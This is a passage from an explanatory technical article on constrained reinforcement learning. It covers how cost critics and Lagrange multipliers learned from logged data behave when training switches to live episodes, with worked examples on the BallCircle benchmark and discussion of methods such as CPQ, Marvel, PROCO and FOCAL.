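# Keeping safety constraints satisfied when reinforcement learning moves from logged data to live training

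## Cost limits and the move from logged data to live training

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives a description of the current state, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and training adjusts the network to increase total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for events such as collisions, boundary crossings and damage. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays under a limit.

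Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors on a robot or a car may be expensive. Researchers therefore often begin with offline training, in which a policy learns from logged data (recordings of earlier behaviour) without taking any live action. Live training, also called online training, then improves the policy beyond what it could learn from the log. Problems tend to start at this switch, when either cost jumps in the live episodes or the policy stays so cautious that it stops improving.

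### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. Every step yields a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t \ge 0$. An episode of $T$ steps leaves a trajectory $\tau$, whose return is $R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t$ and whose cumulative cost is $C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

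$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ are the expected return and the expected cumulative cost of policy $\pi$, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The expectation runs over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices.

BallCircle, a simulated task, makes this concrete. It belongs to Bullet-Safety-Gym, an open-source set of 16 environments that Gronauer (2022) built on the PyBullet physics engine. A ball rolls freely on a plane for 200 steps and earns reward for moving fast around a target circle. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward and cost of the Circle tasks, leaving aside a term specific to each robot, as

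$$r=\frac{x\,v_y-y\,v_x}{1+\left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-\rho\right|},\qquad c=\begin{cases}1 & |x|>x_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the ball's position, $(v_x,v_y)$ its velocity and $\rho$ the radius of the circle. The safe zone is narrower than the circle, so a ball that follows the circle leaves the zone on both sides in every lap. The cost of an episode is the number of steps the ball spends outside the zone, from 0 to 200. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at 20, or one step in ten.

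The logged data come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the 38 datasets that accompany the benchmark paper. Each log pools trajectories from several constrained algorithms trained under many different cost limits, with some trajectories removed where many had similar returns and costs, so that it mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. The BallCircle log holds 886 trajectories, none with a cost above 80. DSRL is still in use, including for all the experiments in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026).

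### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

Gradient methods climb a single score, and a hard limit does not fit into one. The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price on cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. We recover the original problem by choosing the worst-case $\lambda$ for each policy, the one that makes $L$ smallest, and then maximising over policies. If a policy's cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ drives $L$ to minus infinity. If the cost is under the limit, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the expected return. The maximisation therefore rules out every policy over the limit and ranks the others by return.

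In practice algorithms take the two choices in the opposite order, $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, and alternate between them. With $\lambda$ fixed, they improve the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. With the policy fixed, they move $\lambda$ downhill on $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\kappa-J_c(\pi)$, so a step of size $\alpha$ against it gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-\kappa)\bigr).$$

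This rule is dual ascent. The multiplier rises while cost is over the limit, falls while cost is under it, and never goes below zero. The name fits the opposite sign convention, in which the policy minimises a loss and the multiplier maximises it.

Take two invented policies for BallCircle. The fast one has a return of 600 and a cost of 100. The cautious one has a return of 170 and a cost of 11. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each has the same cost in every episode. With the limit at 20, their Lagrangian values are

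$$L_{\text{fast}}=600-80\lambda,\qquad L_{\text{cautious}}=170+9\lambda.$$

At $\lambda=0$, the fast policy's value is 430 higher than the cautious policy's. The two values are equal at $\lambda=430/89\approx4.83$, and above that the cautious policy has the higher value.

Dual ascent now runs with $\alpha=0.01$ and one update per episode, always using whichever policy has the higher value. From $\lambda=0$, each fast episode adds 0.8 to the multiplier, so it takes seven episodes, each with a cost of 100, to pass 4.83. From $\lambda=50$, each cautious episode subtracts only 0.09, so the fast policy isn't used for 502 episodes. The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises because the cautious policy is only 9 under the limit, while the fast one is 80 over it. From either start, the multiplier ends up fluctuating around 4.83, with one fast episode for about every nine cautious ones.

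### Average, per-episode and per-step constraints

That pattern satisfies the constraint. If the fast policy runs in a share $p$ of the episodes, the average cost is $100p+11(1-p)$, which reaches the limit of 20 at $p=9/89$, or about 10%. The average return is then about 213, the highest that any mixture of the two policies can achieve within the limit. No single episode costs close to 20, however, since about nine in ten cost 11 and the rest cost 100, five times the limit.

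Whether this counts as safe depends on how one writes the constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations. These are three of them, with BallCircle's limit filled in and without discounting:

- Average: $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le20$.
- Every episode: $\Pr[C(\tau)\le20]=1$.
- Every step: $\Pr[c_t\le\xi]=1$ for all $t$, where $\xi$ is a limit on the cost of a single step.

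The mixture meets the average constraint but breaks the per-episode one. The cautious policy meets both, provided its cost is 11 in every episode, not just on average. Neither meets a per-step constraint with a limit $\xi$ below 1. Each step in BallCircle costs either 0 or 1, so such a limit requires the agent never to leave the zone, and the cautious policy is outside it for 11 steps per episode.

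Wachi and colleagues explain that the average constraint is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so the Lagrangian can combine them and ordinary reinforcement learning methods apply. However, the constraint only weakly limits the cost of any one episode. With an average of 20, as many as one episode in five can cost 100 if the others cost nothing.

A per-episode limit also means that a policy using only the current state can be far from the best available, as Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. In their example, the agent chooses between left, which brings reward and one unit of damage, and right, which ends the episode. With a budget of $\Delta$ units, the best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. The state is the same at each decision, so only a policy with a record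 of past damage can follow this plan. They solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. In BallCircle, this would be a counter that starts at 20 and drops by one for each step outside the zone.

A middle option is to require that the agent stay safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this alongside the average constraint and notes that, with a suitable choice of cost, the average constraint implies the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. The probability of ever leaving the zone is at most the expected number of steps outside it, so guaranteeing $\delta=0.05$ this way would require lowering BallCircle's limit from 20 to 0.05. Averaging over the steps within an episode has a similar weakness, because a high average probability of being in the safe set is necessary but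 not sufficient for safety throughout the episode (*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, 2019).

Most of the experiments on moving from logged to live training use the average constraint.

### Why a log misjudges unfamiliar actions

So far the cost of each policy has been a known number. A learning algorithm has to estimate it, and for this it uses critics. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ predicts the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. The policy update then favours actions with a high value of $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. To train the cost critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with cost $c$ and moves $Q_c(s,a)$ towards the target

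$$y=c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, keeps the sums stable. It also gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost at the last step of a 200-step episode counts about 0.14 times as much as the same cost at the first step. A discounted estimate therefore can't be compared directly with a limit of 20 on the undiscounted count.

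Errors can enter the target through $a'$. The log records the step from $s$ to $s'$, but the policy under training chooses $a'$, and the log may contain no such action in that state. No recorded outcome constrains the critic's value for this out-of-distribution action, so the network extrapolates. The target then carries the error back to $(s,a)$, and from there to earlier states. Policy improvement makes this worse because it searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, and so tends to find actions whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. In live training the agent would take the action, incur the cost and correct the estimate, but offline the error remains.

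In their paper on the decision transformer, Liu and colleagues give an example with three actions that have rewards 1, 2 and 3 and costs 0, 0 and 10. The log contains only the first two actions. Because rewards rise from one action to the next and every recorded cost is zero, a model may well rate the third action as both best and safe. A policy that always takes the top-rated action then has an expected cost of 10. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their rewards chooses the third action half the time, which lowers the expected cost to 5 but does not correct the model's mistaken estimate.

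Errors in cost are harder to tolerate than errors in reward. Adding 10 to every reward estimate does not change which policy ranks highest, but adding 10 to every cost estimate does, because dual ascent compares cost with a fixed limit. The cautious policy above has a true cost of 11 but would appear to cost 21, and the multiplier would keep rising even though the policy is within the limit. Underestimating cost would let an unsafe policy pass.

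Both kinds of error seem to occur. In the DSRL benchmark, CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning), a method with a deliberately pessimistic cost critic, ended with a cost 12.5 times the limit on one task with a simulated car and buttons. On the driving tasks, its cost and reward were both close to zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the swings of the critic-based methods to the difficulty of estimating cost from logged data. This explanation is plausible, but their results tables show only final rewards and costs, with no direct measurement of the critics' errors.

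Offline methods respond with conservatism. Some keep the policy close to the logged actions. Others train a conservative cost critic, which overestimates the cost of out-of-distribution actions. A common form is

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]-\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\nu}\bigl[Q_c(s,a)\bigr].$$

The first term fits the critic to the log $D$. The second, with strength $\psi>0$, raises the cost estimates for actions from $\nu$, a generator of out-of-distribution actions. This tradeoff is sensible for a policy that has to work without further data, because a missed opportunity usually does less harm than an unsafe action.

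But conservatism does not guarantee a safe starting point. On BallCircle, only two of the seven offline methods in the benchmark had an average cost under the limit. CPQ averaged 0.76 times the limit, and plain imitation of the safe trajectories averaged 0.65 times. The other five ranged from 1.07 to 4.71 times the limit. These figures are averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

### Two ways for the transition to fail

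On BallCircle, Chen and colleagues started with an offline policy whose return was 166 at a cost of 11, close to the invented cautious policy. Live training with corrected critics and a faster multiplier controller raised the return to about 604 at a cost of 19.8. The log and the pessimism of offline training, rather than the task itself, had therefore kept the first policy's return low.

The transition runs from the first live episode after offline training until cost has settled under the limit. An episode's excess cost during the transition is the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. The simplest approach is a warm start, which begins live training with the offline policy and critics unchanged. Chen and colleagues observed warm starts fail in two opposite ways on BallCircle.

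The first problem is stagnation far below the cost limit. After 100 policy updates, with three live episodes for each, the policy that began with a return of 166 and a cost of 11 had fallen to a return of 54.7 and a cost of zero. After 500 updates, or some 1,500 episodes, its return was 176.6, roughly where it started, and its cost was 18.5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the critic's cost estimates, which are near zero for familiar behaviour because most logged actions have zero cost, but high for unfamiliar behaviour because of the conservative penalty. A policy that follows these estimates has little incentive to leave the logged region, even with 20 units of cost to spare.

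The second is a rise in cost. Here the offline policy came from BEAR-lag, which limits departures from the logged behaviour and adds a Lagrange multiplier. The policy started at a return of 394 and a cost of 19, just inside the limit. After 100 updates the cost was 101.9 and the return had dropped to 174.5. After 500 updates the cost was still 100.

Slow dual ascent cannot be the whole explanation, because both runs used the same live algorithm, with the faster multiplier controller in place of dual ascent. The offline method alone doesn't determine whether the policy stagnates or its cost rises, either. CPQ led to stagnation on BallCircle, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a speed limit, cost rose from 17 to 180.5 after a warm start from CPQ. The obvious remedy for each problem can also worsen the other. A less pessimistic critic frees the policy to explore but exposes it to more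 cost, while a larger multiplier lowers cost but can keep the policy from changing.

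## Experiments on cost critics learned from logged data

Both warm starts that failed on BallCircle began live training with critics that an offline method had fitted to the log. Critics determine which actions the policy update favours, so several groups have tried to correct critics learned offline, either before the first live episode or during live training. The most direct evidence concerns critics from CPQ, which makes its cost critic deliberately pessimistic.

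### How CPQ raises the cost of unfamiliar actions

Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced CPQ in 2022. Chen and colleagues use it for the offline stage of their own method and set out its losses. To get out-of-distribution actions, CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the log. An encoder network compresses a logged action and its state into a short random code, and a decoder network turns the code and the state back into an action. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so codes near the centre decode to actions typical of the log, while codes far from it tend to decode to unusual ones.

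CPQ raises the predicted cost of the unusual actions through the loss of the cost critic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_c}=\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}[\hat Q_c(s',a')]\bigr)^2\Bigr]-\psi\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\bigl[Q_c(s,a)\bigr]$$

This is the conservative loss from the previous section with the target written out. Here $\hat Q_c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from moving at every step, and $\nu$ is the distribution of the generated actions.

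How much does the penalty add? Suppose that the critic can set the value of each action independently and that the target stays fixed at $y$. Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ in the log, and $\nu(a\mid s)$ its probability among the generated actions. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q_c(s,a)=y+\frac{\psi}{2}\,\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}.$$

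The critic's cost estimate rises by $0.1\psi$ for an action that makes up half of the log and a tenth of the generated actions, and by $25\psi$ for one that makes up 1% of the log and half of the generated actions. For an action missing from the log, the formula has no upper limit, so the estimate depends on how the network generalises and how long training runs. The critic's high values therefore discourage actions but have no fixed relation to their true cost.

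CPQ then uses the cost critic to mask the updates of the reward critic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_r}=\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(Q_r(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s',a')<l\}\,Q_r(s',a')\bigr]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the predicted cost is below a threshold $l$ and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises the same masked quantity, $\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s,a)<l\}\,Q_r(s,a)$, so an action whose predicted cost is at or above $l$ has value zero.

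This has two side effects. If every likely action in the next state is over the threshold, the target is only the immediate reward, as though the episode ended there. If the permitted actions lead to negative future reward, a masked action looks better than they do because its value is set to zero. In both cases an error in the cost critic becomes an error in the reward critic, and correcting the cost critic later doesn't undo it.

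More recent results for CPQ show the same swings as the original DSRL benchmark. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports that CPQ's cost reached 40 times the limit on a task with a simulated car and buttons, while on the driving tasks CPQ again stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward. On BallCircle, its cost was 4.37 times the limit. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the same BallCircle scores but state a limit of 10 instead of 5, so both papers probably report the same measurement.

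### Why the policy stays near the log

Chen and colleagues attribute the stagnation after a warm start from CPQ to a cost critic that assigns almost no cost to familiar actions and high cost to unfamiliar ones. The low estimates for familiar actions come from sparse costs. When they plotted the states of BallCircle in two dimensions, reward was spread across the whole plot, while cost appeared only at isolated points and in small clusters.

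An invented example shows how an overestimated cost affects live training. A familiar action has a reward value of 50 and a predicted cost of 0.5. An unfamiliar action has a true reward of 150 and a true cost of 8, but the offline critic predicts a cost of 300. Each action's score is its reward minus its cost times a multiplier, here 1. The familiar action scores 49.5. The unfamiliar action's true score is 142, but its predicted score is −150, so the policy stays with the familiar action.

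The loss used in live training no longer includes the conservative penalty, but the estimate of 300 that the penalty produced remains until the agent takes the action, or one like it, and observes the cost. Because the policy avoids such actions, the correction may take a very long time.

### Re-fitting both critics before live training

The remedy in Marvel, as they call their method, is value pre-alignment. It freezes the offline policy $\pi_0$ and continues training both critics on the log, this time without the penalty and the mask. The critics then estimate what $\pi_0$ itself would earn and cost. No live episodes are necessary for this. The two losses are

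$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_r}^{\text{VPA}}=\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(Q_r(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}[\hat Q_r(s',a')-\alpha_r\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{Q_c}^{\text{VPA}}=\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(Q_c(s,a)-c-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}[\hat Q_c(s',a')-\alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Live training then starts from the unchanged policy and the re-fitted critics, with a controller in place of dual ascent.

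The average of $-\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')$ is the entropy $H$ of the policy in state $s'$, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Following the target forward through time shows what the entropy term adds:

$$Q_c^{\text{VPA}}(s,a)=Q_c^{\pi_0}(s,a)+\alpha_c\,S(s,a),\qquad S(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t H\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The term $\alpha_r S(s,a)$ is added to the reward critic in the same way. Positive entropy raises both estimates, making the reward estimate more optimistic and the cost estimate more pessimistic.

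Chen and colleagues describe the effect this way in their main text. In one appendix, however, they call the same combination optimistic about both reward and cost, and in another they note that the entropy is typically a negative single-digit number. Entropy can be negative because a continuous policy has a probability density, which can exceed 1. For a normal distribution over a single action dimension, entropy is negative whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.24. Negative entropy lowers both estimates, which makes the term pessimistic about reward and optimistic about cost.

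The size of the shift matters more than its sign. With coefficients $\alpha_r=0.001$ and $\alpha_c=0.0005$ and a discount factor of 0.99, a constant entropy of −5 would lower the reward estimates by about 0.5 and the cost estimates by about 0.25, a quarter of the cost of one step outside the zone. A shift that is equal for all actions also doesn't change which action the policy prefers. Only differences in $S$ do that. Whatever the sign of the entropy, they raise both critics' estimates for an action that leads to states where $\pi_0$ is unsure, relative to one that leads to states where $\pi_0$ is nearly certain.

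In the policy's objective, $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, the two additions combine to

$$(\alpha_r-\lambda\alpha_c)\,S(s,a)=0.0005\,(2-\lambda)\,S(s,a).$$

While the multiplier is below 2, this term acts as a small bonus for going where the offline policy was unsure, and above 2 it becomes a penalty. The multiplier is small at the start of live training, so the term encourages exploration at first, and its cost part only reduces the bonus.

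Removing the conservative penalty is a larger source of optimism. After re-fitting, the estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic, which the researchers welcome because it encourages exploration. But the loss does not prevent the cost critic from underestimating the cost of those actions.

### What the rank correlations measure

Chen and colleagues tested the critics by comparing the critics' predictions with simulated outcomes. From each chosen starting pair of state and action, they ran the offline policy ten times and averaged the reward and cost. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and simulated values, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. The starting pairs were either taken from the log or chosen at random, in which case they could lie outside the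 logged data. In CarRun, the other task, a simulated car drives along a corridor and incurs cost for leaving it or going too fast.

| Critic | BallCircle, logged states | BallCircle, random states | CarRun, logged states | CarRun, random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, before | −0.39 | −0.24 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Reward, after | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Cost, before | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.24 |
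| Cost, after | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

The improvement on logged states is large, but these states come from the data used for re-fitting, so random states are the harder test. If the predicted and simulated values followed a joint normal distribution, a critic with a correlation of 0.83 would order about 82% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. The share would be about 62% at a correlation of 0.36. At 0.13, the result for cost on CarRun, it would be 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

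For safety, the critic's accuracy matters most in unfamiliar states. The offline policy on BallCircle already kept its cost at 11, so errors about its usual behaviour do little harm. But live training had to change that behaviour considerably to raise the return from 166 to about 604, and at first only the critic could guide it on the cost of new behaviour. Overestimating an action's cost only lowers the reward. However, the policy update favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and live episodes correct such an error only after the agent has taken the action and incurred the cost.

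A critic can have a high rank correlation and still misrank the actions the policy has to choose between, because the policy compares actions in the same state, while the correlation covers pairs from many different states. Suppose there are three positions on BallCircle with two possible actions in each, and cost depends far more on the position than on the action. A critic that ranks the positions correctly but reverses the two actions in each has a rank correlation of 0.83, which matches the BallCircle result on logged states. A policy that used this critic to minimize cost would choose the more costly action every time.

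Rank correlation also ignores scale. If a critic halves every cost, its ranking is still perfect, and the live algorithm can compensate by doubling the multiplier. But one multiplier can't compensate for a critic that is accurate inside the safe zone and halves the cost near its edge. Finally, the correlation is measured against the cost of $\pi_0$, so it applies less and less as the policy and its true values change during live training.

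### Which critic held the policy back

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time on BallCircle, keeping their multiplier controller in every run. The offline policy had a return of 166 and a cost of 11.

| Critics re-fitted | Entropy term | Critics before re-fitting | Final return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | From CPQ | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both | No | From CPQ | 511.3 | 16.9 |
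| Reward only | No | From CPQ | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost only | No | From CPQ | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both | Yes | New networks | 1.2 | 51.0 |

The two runs with a single re-fitted critic had no entropy term, so they should be compared with 511.3 rather than 603.9. Re-fitting only the reward critic more than doubled the offline return. Re-fitting only the cost critic left the return lower than before live training and below the plain warm start's 176.6. A misleading cost critic therefore cannot be the whole reason for stagnation on BallCircle. The reward critic tended to rank logged states in reverse, with a correlation of −0.39, while the cost critic's correlation was 0.17.

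CPQ's mask could reconcile this with the diagnosis of sparse costs. Where the cost critic wrongly predicted a high cost, the mask set future reward to zero, and the reward critic learned those zeros. Much of the harm from sparse costs may therefore have come through the reward critic. Testing this would require an offline method with a pessimistic cost critic and no mask.

The cost critic still matters for keeping cost down. When only the reward critic was re-fitted, cost on CarRun rose sharply above the limit during live training, and results on BallCircle, CarCircle and HalfCheetah varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute this to optimism about reward combined with overestimated cost, which they say makes the agent neglect cost. This is hard to follow, since overestimated cost should make the policy more careful. The rank correlations suggest a simpler explanation. Before re-fitting,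 the cost critic on CarRun had a rank correlation of −0.43 on logged states, so it tended to rate the more costly behaviour as less costly.

Chance may account for part of the entropy term's gain of about 93 points of return. With an entropy of −5, the term changes the reward target by only 0.005 per step, while a return of 604 over 200 steps is about 3 per step. Changing the coefficients also had little effect on the final results. Each experiment used five random seeds, and the ablation table doesn't report the spread between them.

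When new networks replaced the offline critics, return fell to almost nothing and cost ended at 51. Chen and colleagues conclude that the offline critics, though inaccurate, contain useful knowledge. They also mention that re-fitting runs for a limited number of steps, so the new networks may have had too little training. The multiplier controller could not keep cost under the limit with such poor critics.

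It also matters which policy's behaviour the critics are fitted to. In another test, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the whole log and fitted the critics to that policy. Cost then stayed above the limit in live training, which they attribute to unsafe behaviour the policy had copied from the log. On AntRun, where a simulated four-legged robot runs along a corridor, the full method did not significantly improve reward or cost.

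### Re-fitting without a cost limit

Experiments without a cost constraint suggest that re-fitting alone may not be enough. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, also re-fit the critic to the frozen offline policy before live training. With soft actor-critic (SAC), which Marvel extends with a multiplier, their target also contains an entropy term. When they then updated the policy with the re-fitted critic, the policy's performance dropped sharply at the start and did not recover, whether they kept the critic fixed or let it change with the policy.

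Their explanation is that the critic and the policy disagree. The policy's most likely action need not have the highest value in the re-fitted critic, because the critic can overestimate actions that the log hardly covers. They therefore add a second step, value alignment. In SAC, the optimal policy satisfies $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state. The difference in value between two actions thus follows from their probabilities. Luo and colleagues take the offline policy's best action $\dot a$ as an anchor and limit the value of every other action to

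$$Q(s,\dot a)-\alpha\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{off}}(\dot a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

An action one-tenth as likely as the anchor must be worth at least $2.3\alpha$ less. With aligned critics, performance was stable.

Marvel has no such step, but re-fitting its critics raised the return on BallCircle from 166 to 511, even without the entropy term. The tasks and offline methods differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, re-fitting may not work equally well for every offline policy.

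Value alignment has no obvious equivalent for cost. An upper limit on the reward of unlikely actions would correspond to a minimum on their cost, and a high minimum would bring back the pessimism that re-fitting removes. Luo and colleagues tested their method in live training on simulated tasks, but only for reward. The "constrained fine-tuning" in their title refers to a term that regularises the policy updates, not to a cost limit.

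### Generating cost data when violations are rare

A re-fitted cost critic can learn about violations only from those in the log, and in some applications there are hardly any. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states are safe, so a critic trained on this log would rate them as harmless, although the robot's momentum would have caused a collision a few steps later.

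Their method, PROCO, produces the missing violations in simulation:

1. A large language model receives a description of the task and its safety rule and writes a cost function, with instructions to be stricter than the rule.
2. The method checks the function against up to 100 real unsafe steps, all of which it must identify, and against the safe log, of which it may flag only a certain share. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.
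3. A set of networks learns from the log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from logged states, the method simulates short trajectories with added noise and keeps those that contain a violation. They train the safety critics, while the reward critic and the policy still learn from the real log.

Xue and colleagues tested offline methods on 17 navigation and speed-limit tasks after removing all unsafe data from the logs. CCAC, which uses a conservative cost critic, did worst, with an average cost of 12.6 times the limit and only three tasks within it. This suggests that pessimism about unfamiliar actions cannot replace examples of violations. Adding PROCO to another offline method, FISOR, raised the number of tasks within the limit from none to 15 and lowered average cost from 10.7 to 0.6 times the limit, but it also reduced normalised reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

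Prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated trajectories. On the navigation tasks, where the next state was harder to predict, longer simulations made the policies less safe. All training was offline, so it is still unknown whether the generated violations would reduce cost after a switch to live training. A policy that earns so little reward would also have to change a great deal once live training began, and warm starts have had problems during such changes.

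### Predicting whether a violation is avoidable

A different response to sparse costs is to change what the critic predicts. A feasibility critic ignores the total amount of cost and estimates whether the agent can still avoid every future violation. FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, gives each safe state the value $h=-1$ and each unsafe state $h=25$. The feasibility of a state is then the worst value on the path ahead under the policy that keeps this worst value lowest:

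$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t).$$

A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s)\le0$. The critic learns from the target $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\bigl(h(s),V_h(s')\bigr)$, which passes the worst future value of $h$ back to earlier states instead of adding up costs.

If a single violation is unavoidable in $k$ steps, the target gives the state a value of $26\gamma^k-1$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=100$, this is about 8.5, which clearly marks the state as infeasible, while an ordinary cost critic would predict 0.37. The value is above zero up to 324 steps before the violation. This would fall to 68 steps if unsafe states had the value 1 instead of 25, so the choice of 25 partly determines how early the critic's value becomes positive.

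Wang and Zhang object to this dependence on discounting. Their method, MoViL, starts with all states that are safe now. It then labels a logged step as viable for $k+1$ steps if no violation occurs and the next state is viable for $k$ steps, and repeats this for longer horizons. Since every label is either 0 or 1, the signal doesn't fade with distance. They compared MoViL with FISOR, which uses the same kind of discounted critic as FOCAL, on a simulated car steering around an obstacle. FISOR classified 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe but no unsafe states as safe. MoViL was more accurate overall and classified 0.6% of the safe states as unsafe, but it also classified 0.4% of the unsafe states as safe, which is the dangerous kind of error.

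The MoViL experiments also tested a variant that used an ordinary cost critic to choose every action, always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On eight simulated robot tasks, this variant had a higher average cost and a much lower return than the full method, which uses the cost critic only when the policy's own action fails the viability test.

FOCAL kept average cost within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks in its paper, and MoViL did so on all 17 in its own. Both were trained only offline. Moving them to live training with a multiplier would take more than swapping critics, because a feasibility value is not an amount of cost that the algorithm can weigh against reward. The goal also differs. A feasibility critic rules out any avoidable step outside the zone, while the policy that Marvel reached on BallCircle had a cost of 19.8 against a limit of 20.

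### Pessimism during live training

During live training, an algorithm can also base its pessimism on the spread of its predictions. COX-Q, from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), combines exploration with a cost critic that does this. Each of its critics predicts a set of quantiles, which describe the whole distribution of future reward or cost instead of just the average. The method discards the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions to keep its estimates conservative.

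Discarding the lowest predictions suits sparse costs, where an average can hide a rare but large cost. Suppose two critics, each with five quantiles, predict 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 15 for an action. The average of all ten is 3. Without the four lowest it is 5, and without the seven lowest it is 10. The number of discarded predictions directly controls how pessimistic the estimate is, without generating unfamiliar actions. For exploration, COX-Q uses a separate, optimistic estimate of the return based on the full distribution, so it can try promising actions without making its learning targets optimistic.

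After offline training on a log with few violations, however, all the quantiles for an unfamiliar action may be close to zero. Discarding the lowest would then barely change the estimate, and the action would still look safe.

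## Experiments on setting the Lagrange multiplier for live training

The Lagrange multiplier sets how much reward is needed to offset a unit of cost, which a cost critic doesn't determine even if it ranks every action correctly. Offline training with a Lagrangian method produces a multiplier along with the policy and the critics, so the obvious way to warm-start live training would be to reuse all of them.

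### Why the offline multiplier does not carry over

On BallCircle, Chen and colleagues found that BEAR-lag finished offline training with a multiplier of about 1500. Their live algorithm, SAC-lag, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, needed only about 0.65.

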